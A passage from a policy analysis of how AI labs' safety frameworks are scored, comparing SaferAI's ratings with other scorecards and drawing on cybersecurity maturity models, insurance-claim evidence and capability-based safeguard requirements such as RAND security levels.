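| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best practice of all twelve | 51% | 75% | 54% | 28% | 47% |

The benchmark is deliberately demanding because it comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. The bottom row is a fairer guide to what companies could do now. For that row, SaferAI took the best mark any company got on each criterion and combined those marks using the usual weights. A company that copied all its peers' best practices would score 51%, nearly three times the median.

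A company that combined the best practices would score 75% in governance, against a median of 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. AI companies could copy these practices, but most haven't. Only Anthropic has anything close to an executive risk officer, and the median score on that criterion is zero. In risk analysis, the combined best practices would score only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet, in which case stronger commitments alone wouldn't raise the score much.

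The 51% probably overstates what the leading labs could easily do. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five that SaferAI treats as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Companies outside that group may have found better practices, but they may also find it easier to make promises that they are unlikely to have to keep soon. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. This connection affects the combined 51% as well as the ranking, because G42 has the top marks for a management risk committee and for external audits.

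SaferAI gave Anthropic 34% for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. Anthropic (2026) replaced that with a third version in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The third version dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Version 2.2 got 50% on the criterion about halting development, which carries about 3% of the total weight. Losing all of those marks would lower Anthropic's score by about 1.6 points, enough to put it behind OpenAI if nothing else changed. But the new policy has sections on risk reports and external review, which could raise its score on other criteria.

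### Credit for a threshold in the wrong place

SaferAI's input-based score rises when a company commits to a safeguard, whether or not the safeguard is in force. Stelling and colleagues say they assess whether commitments are present, not how good they are. A company earns marks for defining a capability threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that a dangerous model would fall below it, and for committing to outside audits even if it picks auditors who know too little to find a problem.

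The raters are sometimes stricter than this suggests. They gave Meta only half marks for its promise to stop development when safeguards fail, partly because the promise applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. But they can't judge from a framework whether a sensibly worded threshold is set at the right level. They would need internal documents and evidence of how well the safeguards perform to judge that.

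SaferAI's raters examined only documents, so a company could score 100% on a criterion without having done any of the work, and a company with strong but unpublished practices could score close to zero. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) nevertheless said that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in exemplary fashion. SaferAI's own description of the top marks encourages this reading because it uses the word "implementation".

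A company's conduct can diverge widely from its framework, as xAI's did. The company had promised to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Its draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. xAI left the thresholds out of the final framework, which it published in August 2025. A requirement-based score that used the draft thresholds would have depended on what extra protection xAI had added for Grok 4. SaferAI's score can fall because xAI removed the thresholds, but not because a model exceeded them.

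A company's score doesn't depend on how capable its models are. Cohere's framework excludes nuclear and radiological risks and models that copy themselves, because it considers research on these dangers immature. SaferAI gave it 10% for justifying its exclusions. Cohere could improve that mark by showing that its models are too weak to pose these dangers, but it would still lose marks on many other criteria for failing to describe safeguards that weak models might not need. Its overall score of 8% is good evidence that its framework is thin, but readers can infer little from it about how much danger the company poses.

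### Asking whether the safeguards are enough

Some of SaferAI's criteria call for reasoning about the safeguards that models require. Under one, companies earn credit for showing that each pairing of a danger threshold with a level of protection keeps residual risk within their stated tolerance. For full marks, a company must say how confident it is and support this with evidence and an account of how harm could occur. A company gets no credit for pointing to a competitor's lower standards.

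Three further criteria, covering security, misuse and loss of control, reward evidence that planned safeguards will reach the required level. For misuse, SaferAI gives the example of a company whose experiments show that a certain amount of training would make a model resist 99.9% of jailbreaks. A company that provided all this would state both R, the protection its models require, and C, the protection it expects to have, with reasons to believe each figure.

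The highest mark for evidence on misuse safeguards was 25%. On security, Amazon got 50% because it uses formal methods (mathematical proofs that software behaves as designed) for some critical components. None of the twelve companies set a measurable target for misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Without a target, even a company that tested its filters thoroughly would have no stated level to compare the results with.

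These four criteria together carry only about 8% of the total weight, a third as much as governance. A company could score zero on all four and still get about 92%. The low weight is understandable because nobody yet knows how to produce such evidence reliably, and good governance may help a company notice when its safeguards are failing. But a reader who wants to know whether a company's safeguards are sufficient should look at these four scores separately from the total.

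More contentiously, SaferAI marks companies down for letting their required safeguards depend on what competitors do, because each company could lower its standards in response to the others. In the version of its framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, since its own model would then add little risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar provisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could penalise a careful company while its rivals carry on. Both concerns are reasonable, but a requirement should not fall merely because a competitor ignores it, since the model is no less capable of helping an attacker, even if a rival's carelessness may reduce the extra harm from releasing it.

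### Why Meta edges past Google DeepMind

SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind. Other scorecards put Google DeepMind ahead, in one case by a wide margin.

| Rating | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues, published frameworks | 21% | 20% |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 5% | 21% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026, overall | D+ | C |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026, safety frameworks only | C- | C |

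Stelling and colleagues, who cite Google DeepMind's AI Lab Watch score as 20%, attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch's category scores support this explanation. Google DeepMind got 29% for risk assessment and 56% for boosting safety research, while Meta got 1% and 28%. After weighting, these two categories account for more than 11 of the 16 points between the companies. They mostly reward tests and research, which SaferAI doesn't count. The Future of Life Institute's grades also fit the explanation, since Google DeepMind's lead shrinks to a third of a grade when the reviewers consider only safety frameworks.

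Meta's biggest advantage in SaferAI's rating is risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could lead to a catastrophe. Meta described concrete scenarios, including a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company, and the capabilities each would require. It scored 41% for this and Google DeepMind scored 13%, which accounts for a difference of almost three points overall. But Google DeepMind gained back about two and a half points by covering more types of risk. It was the only company to include all four that SaferAI looks for (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research), while Meta didn't mention loss of control.

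Google DeepMind also did better on risk treatment, scoring 27% to Meta's 20%, because it said more about its safeguards. Meta made up the difference with a clearer risk tolerance, a firmer promise to stop development and more detailed plans to look for new dangers after release. Meta also scored slightly higher on governance, though both companies were below the median.

Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind is too small to mean much. In the paper's appendix, which gives slightly different marks on several criteria, Meta leads by 22% to 20%. If Google DeepMind had described its risk tolerance as clearly as Meta did, it would have gained about 1.5 points and overtaken Meta in the main table. It could have done so by adding a page to its framework, without changing any model or safeguard. That page would help outsiders see if the company later accepted more risk, but it would be a poor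 reason to conclude that Google DeepMind had become safer than Meta.

SaferAI's ranking is more relevant for holding a company to its commitments, and it puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch is better for comparing how much work the companies do, and it puts Google DeepMind far ahead. Neither shows which company falls further short of the safeguards its models require.

### A rubric that grades effectiveness

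Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung's *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) gives more prominence to whether a framework would work. It has seven criteria, each graded from A (gold standard) to F (substandard), and 21 indicators to help graders apply them. The criteria fall into three groups: effectiveness (whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it), adherence (whether the company will follow it) and assurance (whether outsiders can verify this).

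Effectiveness is close to a requirement-based standard, because the safeguards that keep risk acceptable depend on what a company's models can do. A threshold set too high would count against a framework's effectiveness, whereas SaferAI might give it credit. The drawback is that graders have to decide for themselves whether a threshold is too high. Stelling and colleagues object that companies can't tell from broad criteria such as "robustness" which practices would satisfy them. They also note that the rubric was proposed without being applied to any company.

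The rubric also suggests a different way of combining grades. In a footnote, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung propose multiplying the three groups instead of averaging them:

score = (w₁ × effectiveness) × (w₂ × adherence) × (w₃ × assurance)

Suppose one framework scores 0.9 for effectiveness, 0.1 for adherence and 0.9 for assurance, while another scores 0.5 on all three. With equal weights, the first has the higher average (0.63 against 0.50), but the second has the higher product (0.125 against 0.08). Multiplying makes sense because a well-designed framework gives little protection if the company ignores it. But the weights in this formula don't affect the ranking, because they multiply every company's score by the same amount. To make effectiveness matter more, a rater would have to raise its score to a power, for example by squaring it.

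## What cybersecurity learned from maturity models

Organisations that defend computer networks had to choose between crediting safeguards and measuring shortfalls long before anyone graded AI labs. Many of them use maturity models, which assign levels based on how developed and routine an organisation's practices are. Critics have criticised these models since the 1990s, and several official schemes now start from a required level of protection instead. Insurers' records also provide some evidence about which measurements are associated with fewer breaches.

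### Climbing the levels

The best-known ladder came from software engineering. In 1986 the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre funded by the US Department of Defense, began work on the Capability Maturity Model (CMM). Its original purpose was to judge whether a government contractor could deliver a software project. Bach (1994), in *The Immaturity of CMM*, lists its five levels:

1. Initial: work is chaotic and depends on individual heroics.
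2. Repeatable: managers run projects with discipline.
3. Defined: the whole organisation follows an established process.
4. Managed: the organisation measures that process in numbers.
5. Optimizing: the organisation keeps improving the process.

Each level has a list of key practices, and an assessor checks whether the company has them. A company finds its level and plans how to reach the next one. It may not skip levels.

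The energy industry uses a shorter ladder for security. According to the US Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2) Program*, the model has more than 350 practices in ten domains, and each practice belongs to one of three levels. The US Department of Energy names the levels Initiated, Performed and Managed. The search for weaknesses in a company's own systems shows how they differ:

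- At level 1, staff assess their systems for vulnerabilities, even if they do so only in an ad hoc way.
- At level 2, they do it periodically and after defined triggers, such as a change to a system.
- At level 3, people independent of those who run the systems do the assessing.

An organisation marks each practice as fully, largely, partially or not implemented. It reaches a level in a domain only if it has fully or largely implemented every practice at that level and below. A company that hires independent testers but has no schedule for testing therefore stays at level 1. A level is stricter than a weighted sum because a strong practice can't make up for a missing one in the same domain.

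C2M2 is still an input-based score. A small rural electricity company and the operator of a national grid reach level 2 with the same practices, though a hostile state has far more reason to attack the grid. The C2M2 document partly corrects for this by advising organisations to choose a target level for each domain and warning that reaching the top level in every domain may not be worth the cost. When an organisation bases these targets on its risks, they become close to requirements.

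### Level envy

James Bach, who had worked on software process at Borland, thought the CMM measured the wrong thing. Level 2 required formal management of a project's requirements, which packaged-software companies rarely did. Bach reckoned that Microsoft, Apple, Lotus and Borland were probably at level 1, the same level as any failed startup. IBM scored high, according to a government auditor Bach had spoken to, even though it had mishandled a project for the Federal Aviation Administration.

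Bach's examples are weaker evidence than they look because they are mostly companies that survived. They leave out Level 1 companies that collapsed, so they show that a company can succeed without the practices, but not that the practices make no difference. His criticism of the evidence for the model is stronger. Companies reported doing well after they adopted it, but nobody had run a controlled comparison with other ways of improving, and few reports of failure had been published.

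Bach also objected to the fixed order of the levels. Borland reviewed each finished project to find out what had gone wrong, which is a way of preventing defects, yet the CMM placed defect prevention at level 5. Training would help a disorganised company most, but the model had no training at level 1, because level 1 meant only that a company had not reached level 2. A company's most urgent problem depends on its circumstances, which a fixed order can't take into account. Bach thought that companies would pursue the next level for its own sake, which he called "level envy".

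The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) moved away from its own Information Assurance Maturity Model, which had helped senior officials plan how to manage information risk. The NCSC's *Maturity models in cyber security* (2018) discussed that model's future. Assessors now use the NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* to judge whether an organisation achieves outcomes, such as being able to respond to and recover from an attack. The framework includes indicators of good practice, which are meant to inform an assessor's judgement rather than serve as a checklist.

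Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director until 2022, was harsher about schemes that certify products. The Stack reported his view that they generally reduce security, because the owners of a system stop thinking about it once they have "some 'certificate of goodness'". One of his worst examples was a scheme for telecoms equipment that produces 21 letters, each showing whether one category of requirements has been met. Levy said this gave the equipment's users no useful information. His complaint was about certificates, but a company can also stop thinking about security once it has reached a maturity level.

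### Spending by risk

Economists have a different objection, which is that a ladder gives no indication of when to stop. Moore (2024), in *Security Economics Knowledge Guide*, explains the most influential alternative, a model by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb. Let v be the chance of a breach if a firm spends nothing more, L the loss from a breach, z the amount the firm spends and S(z, v) the chance of a breach after it has spent that amount. The firm should choose the z that maximises

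[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The net benefit of security spending is the expected loss it prevents minus the amount spent. Each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before, so a firm should stop when another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss.

Suppose that spending $100,000 would halve any firm's chance of a breach, and that S(z, v) = v / (1 + z/100,000). The best amount to spend then depends on the expected loss with no spending, v × L:

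| Expected loss with no spending | Best amount to spend | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| $1 million | about $216,000 | about $316,000 |
| $10 million | $900,000 | $1 million |

A maturity model would set the same next level for all three firms. Under the Gordon-Loeb model, the first should spend nothing on security, and the third should spend about four times as much as the second. The Gordon-Loeb model also led to a rule of thumb that a firm should never spend more than 37% of its expected loss on security.

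Moore warns that the model is conceptual. Gordon and Loeb chose their formulas for mathematical convenience, and a firm can't use them to set a real budget because it rarely knows v or L. The calculation also covers only the firm's own losses, so a firm that spends the ideal amount for itself may spend far too little to protect others. When hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, they exposed the credit reports of 143 million people, and Equifax didn't bear all of the losses.

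### Why the ladders survive

Bill Curtis, who helped write the CMM, replied to Bach directly in *A Mature View of the CMM*. He said that he had shared some of the same misconceptions when he first read about the framework, but that it made more sense once he thought about what had distinguished the well-run projects he had known from the disasters. He added that he had never thought the model perfect. Curtis had a stake in the CMM and was drawing on his own experience, but Bach's evidence was mostly experience too.

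The practical defence is more persuasive. Assessors can quickly check a list of practices at hundreds of organisations and get roughly comparable results. Risk is much harder to estimate. According to Moore, regulators can't measure security as they measure pollution, so they regulate effort and hope that it correlates with security, and "this is what 'maturity levels' are about."

Maturity models are also useful to beginners. Bach conceded in 1994 that the CMM might help companies that knew little about making software. Five years later, he called its list of issues "useful and benign" and reserved his criticism for people who adopted it as a philosophy. Governments still build such models. The *Cyber Security Capability Maturity Model (CS-CMM)* (2025), from New Zealand's NCSC, sets specific requirements for government agencies at each level to help identify what to improve. Capgemini, a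 consultancy, wants organisations to assess themselves by risk but accepts that maturity assessments still have value.

This defence works better for the lower levels of a maturity model than for the upper ones. Nearly every organisation should know which computers it owns and install updates on them, so an assessor can recommend those steps without knowing much about the threat. Whether an organisation also needs independent testers or a team that hunts for hidden intruders depends on who is likely to attack and what they could take.

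### Starting from a requirement

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built its *Cybersecurity Framework* around a comparison of two profiles. An organisation writes a current profile of the security outcomes it achieves now and a target profile of those it needs, given its mission, the threats it faces and its legal duties. It then lists the gaps between them, ranks them and plans how to close them. For example, a hospital might check its office computers for vulnerabilities every month but never check its scanners and infusion pumps. If its target profile includes both, the unchecked medical devices are a gap.

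NIST doesn't turn the gaps into a score. It also lets each organisation choose its own target, so a careless organisation can close every gap by setting a low one. The framework has four tiers, from Partial to Adaptive, that describe how rigorously an organisation manages risk. NIST said in the 2018 version that the tiers "do not represent maturity levels", and it encourages organisations to move to a higher tier when risks are greater or the benefits justify the cost.

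IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems, puts the requirement and the protection on one scale. The engineers divide a plant into zones and give each zone a target security level based on a risk assessment. The levels describe the attacker that the zone must withstand:

- Level 1 is protection against casual or accidental misuse.
- Level 2 covers deliberate attackers with simple methods, few resources and general skills.
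- Level 3 covers sophisticated attackers with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems.
- Level 4 covers sophisticated attackers with extensive resources and strong motivation.

RAND's security levels for model weights follow the same principle. In IEC 62443, engineers can set a separate target level for each of seven kinds of protection, including access control, confidentiality and system integrity. The part of a water plant that controls chemical dosing might need level 3 for integrity but only level 1 for confidentiality, because tampering could poison people while a leak of the settings would do little harm. If that part of the plant achieves level 2 on both, it falls one level short on integrity, and the extra level on confidentiality doesn't make up for that.

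The standard also distinguishes the level a product can provide from the level the plant achieves with it. A controller may be able to provide level 3 protection when properly configured, but the zone gets no credit for that capability if the installer left the default password in place. Scorecards for AI labs seldom make this distinction when they give credit for having a filter or a monitoring system.

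The US Department of Defense uses numbered levels to grade contractors' security in its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme. The original five levels covered how established a contractor's processes were as well as its security practices. In 2021 the department announced that it would drop the process requirements and cut the levels to three, though the programme still has "maturity model" in its name. The level a contractor needs now depends largely on the sensitivity of the information it handles. Contractors that handle only routine contract information must meet 15 basic requirements. Those that handle controlled unclassified information, such as technical data about a weapon, must usually meet the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171. Contractors on some of the most sensitive programmes must meet 24 more.

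At the middle level, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it fails to meet, depending on how much the failure weakens security:

score = 110 − (points for unmet requirements)

A contractor that misses one five-point requirement, two three-point requirements and four one-point requirements scores 110 − 5 − 6 − 4 = 95. The lowest possible score is −203. A contractor with at least 88 points can get a conditional certificate if it already meets nearly all of the three- and five-point requirements, but it must fix what is missing within 180 days.

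Some deductions depend on how much a safeguard covers. A contractor loses five points if it has no multi-factor authentication, which requires users to prove their identity in a second way besides a password. It loses three if only remote users and administrators are covered. The maximum score is 110, so protection beyond the requirements earns no points. The weak point is how the department decides what a contractor needs. A company with drawings of a simple bracket and one with designs for a missile's guidance system may both have to meet the same 110 requirements, though spies will try much harder to steal from the second.

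The UK government's GovAssure scheme ties its requirement more directly to attacks. BSI's *Understanding and addressing cyber risks with GovAssure* explains that officials modelled the likely attacks that would damage government most, and used them to decide what a baseline profile should contain. Organisations with critical functions must meet an enhanced profile. British defence suppliers also answer questions set for a given cyber risk profile, as in the *Cyber Security Model Supplier Assurance Questionnaire Level 3* (2025).

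### Do security scores predict breaches?

Organisations with better security scores should suffer fewer or less harmful attacks. *SoK*, a 2021 review of studies on cyber risk by Woods and Böhme, found that in simple statistics, more security spending and even software updates were often associated with more break-ins. Once researchers accounted for the threat and each organisation's exposure, measures of security did help explain which organisations were compromised, especially when a study combined several measures. Woods and Böhme still couldn't determine which safeguards reduce harm most.

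Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, tried again with industry data, collecting 18 studies that linked safeguards to real incidents. Eleven came from companies and seven from academics. Both authors have ties to Coalition, a cyber insurer whose data they used, and none of the industry studies had undergone ordinary academic peer review.

Part of this evidence comes from outside-in ratings. Companies such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard score organisations by scanning the systems they expose to the internet, without access to their internal networks. Bitsight and the insurance broker Marsh compared such scores with insurance claims from November 2018 to June 2021. Bitsight's overall score was the best predictor of a claim, followed by how quickly a company installed security updates. In a similar study by Marsh and SecurityScorecard, the speed of updates also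 came second, behind a measure that combined several signs of how well a company secured its devices and software.

Bitsight's *The impact of cyber security management practices* (2023) reports a strong relationship between the quality of a firm's practices and its chance of a reported incident. Bitsight sells the ratings, so it benefits from that result. Its overall score also counts signs of existing compromise, such as infected machines, so some of its predictive power may come from spotting companies that are already compromised. That is useful to an insurer, but it doesn't show that better practices prevent attacks.

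Insurers can also learn about safeguards that scanners can't detect, because they ask about them before selling a policy. Marsh compared its clients' answers with their later claims. Woods and Seymour report the figures below, which show how many times less likely a claim was when a company had each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Times less likely to claim |
|---|---|
| Hardening (such as switching off features a system doesn't need) | 5.58 |
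| Tight control of administrator accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of individual computers | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

Multi-factor authentication ranked last among the eleven safeguards Marsh tested, though Microsoft found it cut the risk to individual accounts by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies introduce it unevenly, so an attacker can look for an account without it. Marsh's clients may also face more skilled attackers. Marsh tested each safeguard separately, so a high figure may partly reflect other things careful companies do.

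Woods and Seymour concluded that how an organisation implements a safeguard matters more than whether it has one. Coalition's data fit that conclusion. Policyholders with even one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim, and those running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely. Many of these companies would presumably have said on a questionnaire that they installed updates.

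The studies also show how much exposure matters. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that a company's revenue predicted claims better than any other factor it examined. Among companies that host websites, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and dozens of security measures explained only another 3%. This is partly arithmetic, since a host with ten times as many websites will have more bad ones even if it is just as careful. But a score that ignores exposure can leave out the best predictor of claims or abuse.

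Very little of this evidence tests maturity levels themselves. It mostly concerns scans, single safeguards and combinations of the two. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, mentions a study of Norwegian grid operators, the nearest thing in the paper to a test of a whole management system. That study found that certification to an international security standard had mixed effects on technical security.

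### Why protected firms can suffer more incidents

A safeguard can work well and still seem to make things worse. Imagine that criminals attack 1,000 firms often and another 1,000 rarely. The firms that face frequent attacks have more reason to buy safeguards, so 800 of them do, compared with 200 of the others. In both groups, the safeguards cut the chance of an incident by 40%.

| | With safeguards | Without safeguards |
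|---|---|---|
| Often attacked | 240 incidents in 800 firms (30%) | 100 incidents in 200 firms (50%) |
| Rarely attacked | 12 incidents in 200 firms (6%) | 80 incidents in 800 firms (10%) |
| All firms | 252 incidents in 1,000 firms (25%) | 180 incidents in 1,000 firms (18%) |

Most of the protected firms are the ones that criminals want to attack, so the bottom row alone makes safeguards appear to raise the risk. Statisticians call this confounding, because a third factor, exposure, affects both the safeguards and the incidents. Comparing firms with similar exposure, as in the first two rows, avoids this problem.

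Timing can mislead in the same way. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 American organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with organisations of similar size in the same industries that had not reported an attack. In 2018 the two groups had almost the same protection, with products in an average of 1.87 and 2.01 of twelve security categories. By 2022 the attacked organisations covered 4.31 categories and the others 3.59. Someone who looked only at the 2022 figures would see that the victims had broader security, but not that many of them had bought it after the attack.

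The 2018 figures also show no sign that covering more categories helped an organisation avoid an attack. This is weak evidence against safeguards, because the sample is small and Hajizada and colleagues didn't set out to test this. But it is a further reason to doubt that counting security products is a good way to measure protection.

Gandal and colleagues avoided both problems by using an official survey that asked Israeli companies about 20 safeguards and whether they had had to handle an attack in the previous year. Answering was compulsory, and 81% of the companies replied. In the raw data, companies with more safeguards reported more incidents.

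The researchers needed something that led some companies to adopt more safeguards before the incidents took place. They used government security guidelines from June 2017 and compared companies that said they had fully followed them with companies that knew about them but hadn't, which left 993 companies. Those that had followed the guidelines had an average of 15.8 safeguards, and 42% had handled an incident. The others had an average of 14.7, and 49% had handled one. Dividing the difference of 7 percentage points by 1.1 safeguards gives roughly 6 points less risk for each extra safeguard.

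The full analysis also adjusts for size, industry and other things that attract attackers. For the most exposed companies, Gandal and colleagues estimate that adopting six basic safeguards, including updates, encryption and two-factor authentication, lowers the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. For large companies that use cloud services, having 18 of the 20 safeguards instead of 13 lowers the chance from 81% to 58%.

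This is much better evidence that safeguards work than a simple comparison, but it depends on the assumption that the guidance reduced incidents only by leading companies to adopt more safeguards. Gandal and colleagues treat following the guidance as a sign of vigilance, and vigilant companies may also configure their systems more carefully. If so, some of the reduction attributed to the number of safeguards came from that care. The survey also counted attempted attacks that security staff had to deal with, so a company that was better at noticing attacks could report more of them.

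### From firms to AI labs

The same confounding can affect comparisons of AI labs. The labs with the most capable models tend to have the most safeguards, and they also have the most users and attract the most skilled attackers. A lab with a billion users will probably have more incidents than one with a million, even if it takes more care. The Future of Life Institute counts major incidents in its index, and a reviewer who compares the totals without considering exposure could mark a careful lab down because it has more users. A lab may also add a safeguard, such as a monitoring system, because something has gone wrong, so the safeguard may be a sign of past trouble as well as better protection.

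The findings on multi-factor authentication apply to labs as well. An output filter that covers a lab's chat app but not the interface it sells to businesses leaves an obvious way to bypass the filter. A rater who asks only whether the lab has a filter will miss this gap.

Test results also depend on who chooses the tests. Woods and Seymour describe an analysis of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic safeguards, that used 200 randomly chosen vulnerabilities. The scheme fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137 that affected the analysis's four imaginary companies. Woods and Seymour expect the real figure to be much lower, because attackers don't choose vulnerabilities at random and companies are often slow to install updates. A model's refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests can mislead in the same way.

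AI raters can't use the insurers' method, however. Insurers have many policyholders and a steady supply of claims, so they can check which questionnaire answers go with fewer losses. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in 2026, and the disasters that most concern it have not happened. Raters can't estimate reliable weights from so few cases, so they will have to set the weights in an AI scorecard by judgement for some time.

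Risk-based spending also has to be adapted for AI labs. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would have no connection to the lab that made it. A lab that counted only its own losses would therefore stop adding safeguards much too soon. L, the loss in Gordon and Loeb's formula, would have to include harm to everyone, which is a reason to have someone other than the lab set the requirement.

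Exposure can also change faster at an AI lab than at a power company. A power company's exposure usually changes slowly, and the company can't easily become a less attractive target without shrinking its business. A lab can change its exposure overnight by restricting access to a model or releasing a stronger one. A US defence contractor's full certificate at the middle level lasts three years. A lab may release several generations of models in that time, so a certificate based on the first could be badly out of date before it expired.

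## How capability sets the safeguards required

AI labs' models change so quickly that a fixed list of required safeguards soon goes out of date, but a requirement based on what the models can do can keep up. Deriving such a requirement takes four things: a level of risk that people are willing to accept, a scenario for how a model could cause harm, a measurement of the model's capability, and an estimate of how strong the safeguards must be to keep the risk within that level. Leading labs' safety frameworks include the last three, at least in outline, but mostly omit the acceptable level of risk. The labs can also change the three parts they have included.

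### From accepted risk to required protection

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A developer starts with a risk tolerance, ideally stated as a probability and a severity over a fixed period. It then breaks each threat scenario into steps. For example, a criminal group might use a model to find a weakness in a company's network, write malware to exploit it and get the malware inside. Experts estimate the probability of each step and how far a model would raise it. They might work out which hacking tasks a model would have to master to raise the group's chance of infecting a large American company by 10 percentage points, and those tasks then make up the test.

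Two indicators link a model's capability to the safeguards it requires. A key risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking test, is a proxy for the danger. A key control indicator, such as how often attackers get past a filter, is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards. If the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must meet a threshold too. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, must protect the weights at RAND's SL3 to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. A developer that can't reach the required level must pause development until it can.

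Risk tolerance, capability and safeguards are linked, so fixing any two determines the third. A lab that releases a model of known capability with known safeguards has therefore accepted a particular level of risk, even if it has never worked it out. Campos and colleagues add that labs have few effective safeguards against the worst dangers, so they would have to control risk mainly by limiting capability.

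Engineers who design safety systems for chemical plants use a simpler version of the same reasoning, known as functional safety:

required risk reduction = unmitigated frequency ÷ tolerable frequency

Suppose that 20 criminal groups a year would try to use a model for an attack that causes $500 million in damage, and that one attempt in 100 would succeed if the model had no safeguards. That gives 0.2 successful attacks a year. If the tolerable frequency is 0.01 a year, the calculation is:

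0.2 ÷ 0.01 = 20

The safeguards must stop 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, a 20-fold reduction. If the lab's next model makes each attempt three times as likely to succeed, the required reduction becomes 60-fold, and the safeguards must stop 98.3%. If the lab keeps its old safeguards, three times as many attacks will succeed as it was willing to accept.

Chemical engineers usually have records of how often a valve fails, but nobody has good records of how many attackers would use a model to cause a catastrophe. Attackers also look for ways around safeguards. The 20 groups and the one-in-100 chance are guesses, and if either is ten times too low, the result will be too. Campos and colleagues concede that linking capabilities to risk in numbers is still difficult. But critics have nothing to check when a lab simply calls its safeguards "appropriate", whereas with an explicit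 calculation they can see which guess to challenge.

### RAND's five levels of security

If a developer can't measure protection against theft on a continuous scale, Campos and colleagues would let it use security levels, provided that outsiders audit them. RAND's scale ranks labs by the attackers they can keep away from their model weights:

- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops individual professional hackers looking for an easy target.
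- SL3 stops organised cybercrime groups and malicious insiders.
- SL4 stops the routine operations of the most capable state hacking agencies.
- SL5 stops those agencies even when the theft is a top priority for them.

To choose a level, a lab has to decide who would want to steal the model and how much harm they could do with it. A criminal gang might want a model that writes ransomware, so SL3 could be enough. A model that could automate weapons research would interest governments, which points to SL4 or SL5. The levels don't give the probability of theft, so the formula can't use them directly.

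Google DeepMind ties its capability thresholds to this scale. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary of the current version, the company has raised its security standard for misuse risks to a new "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Those attackers resemble the ones that define SL3, though the company doesn't use that label. On 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind also added "tracked capability levels", which trigger assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches one of the main thresholds.

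### Different requirements for the same danger

The three leading labs all have thresholds for help with biological weapons, but their requirements differ once a model crosses them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and the company announced in August 2026 that it would revise the document. Google DeepMind's threshold is given here in its 2025 wording, as quoted by METR.

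| Framework and threshold | What the model can do | What the lab must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Keep its ASL-3 protections, or better |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a new weapon | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses |
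| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help to create known threats | Meet its High standard for security, and for misuse safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the engineering without human help | Halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources cause extra harm on a severe scale | Meet Security Level 2+ |

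The first, third and fifth rows describe broadly similar capabilities. But ASL-3, "High" and Level 2+ belong to three different scales, so a rater can't tell from the names which lab demands the most. A requirement-based score would first have to convert them to a common scale.

Anthropic's policy also has a column of recommendations for the whole industry, which the table leaves out. For new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced groups couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably take security of about SL4. In its own plan, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It expects to meet its industry recommendation for known weapons but doesn't say the same about new ones. For models that could automate AI research, it says it can't guarantee the level of safety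 on its own.

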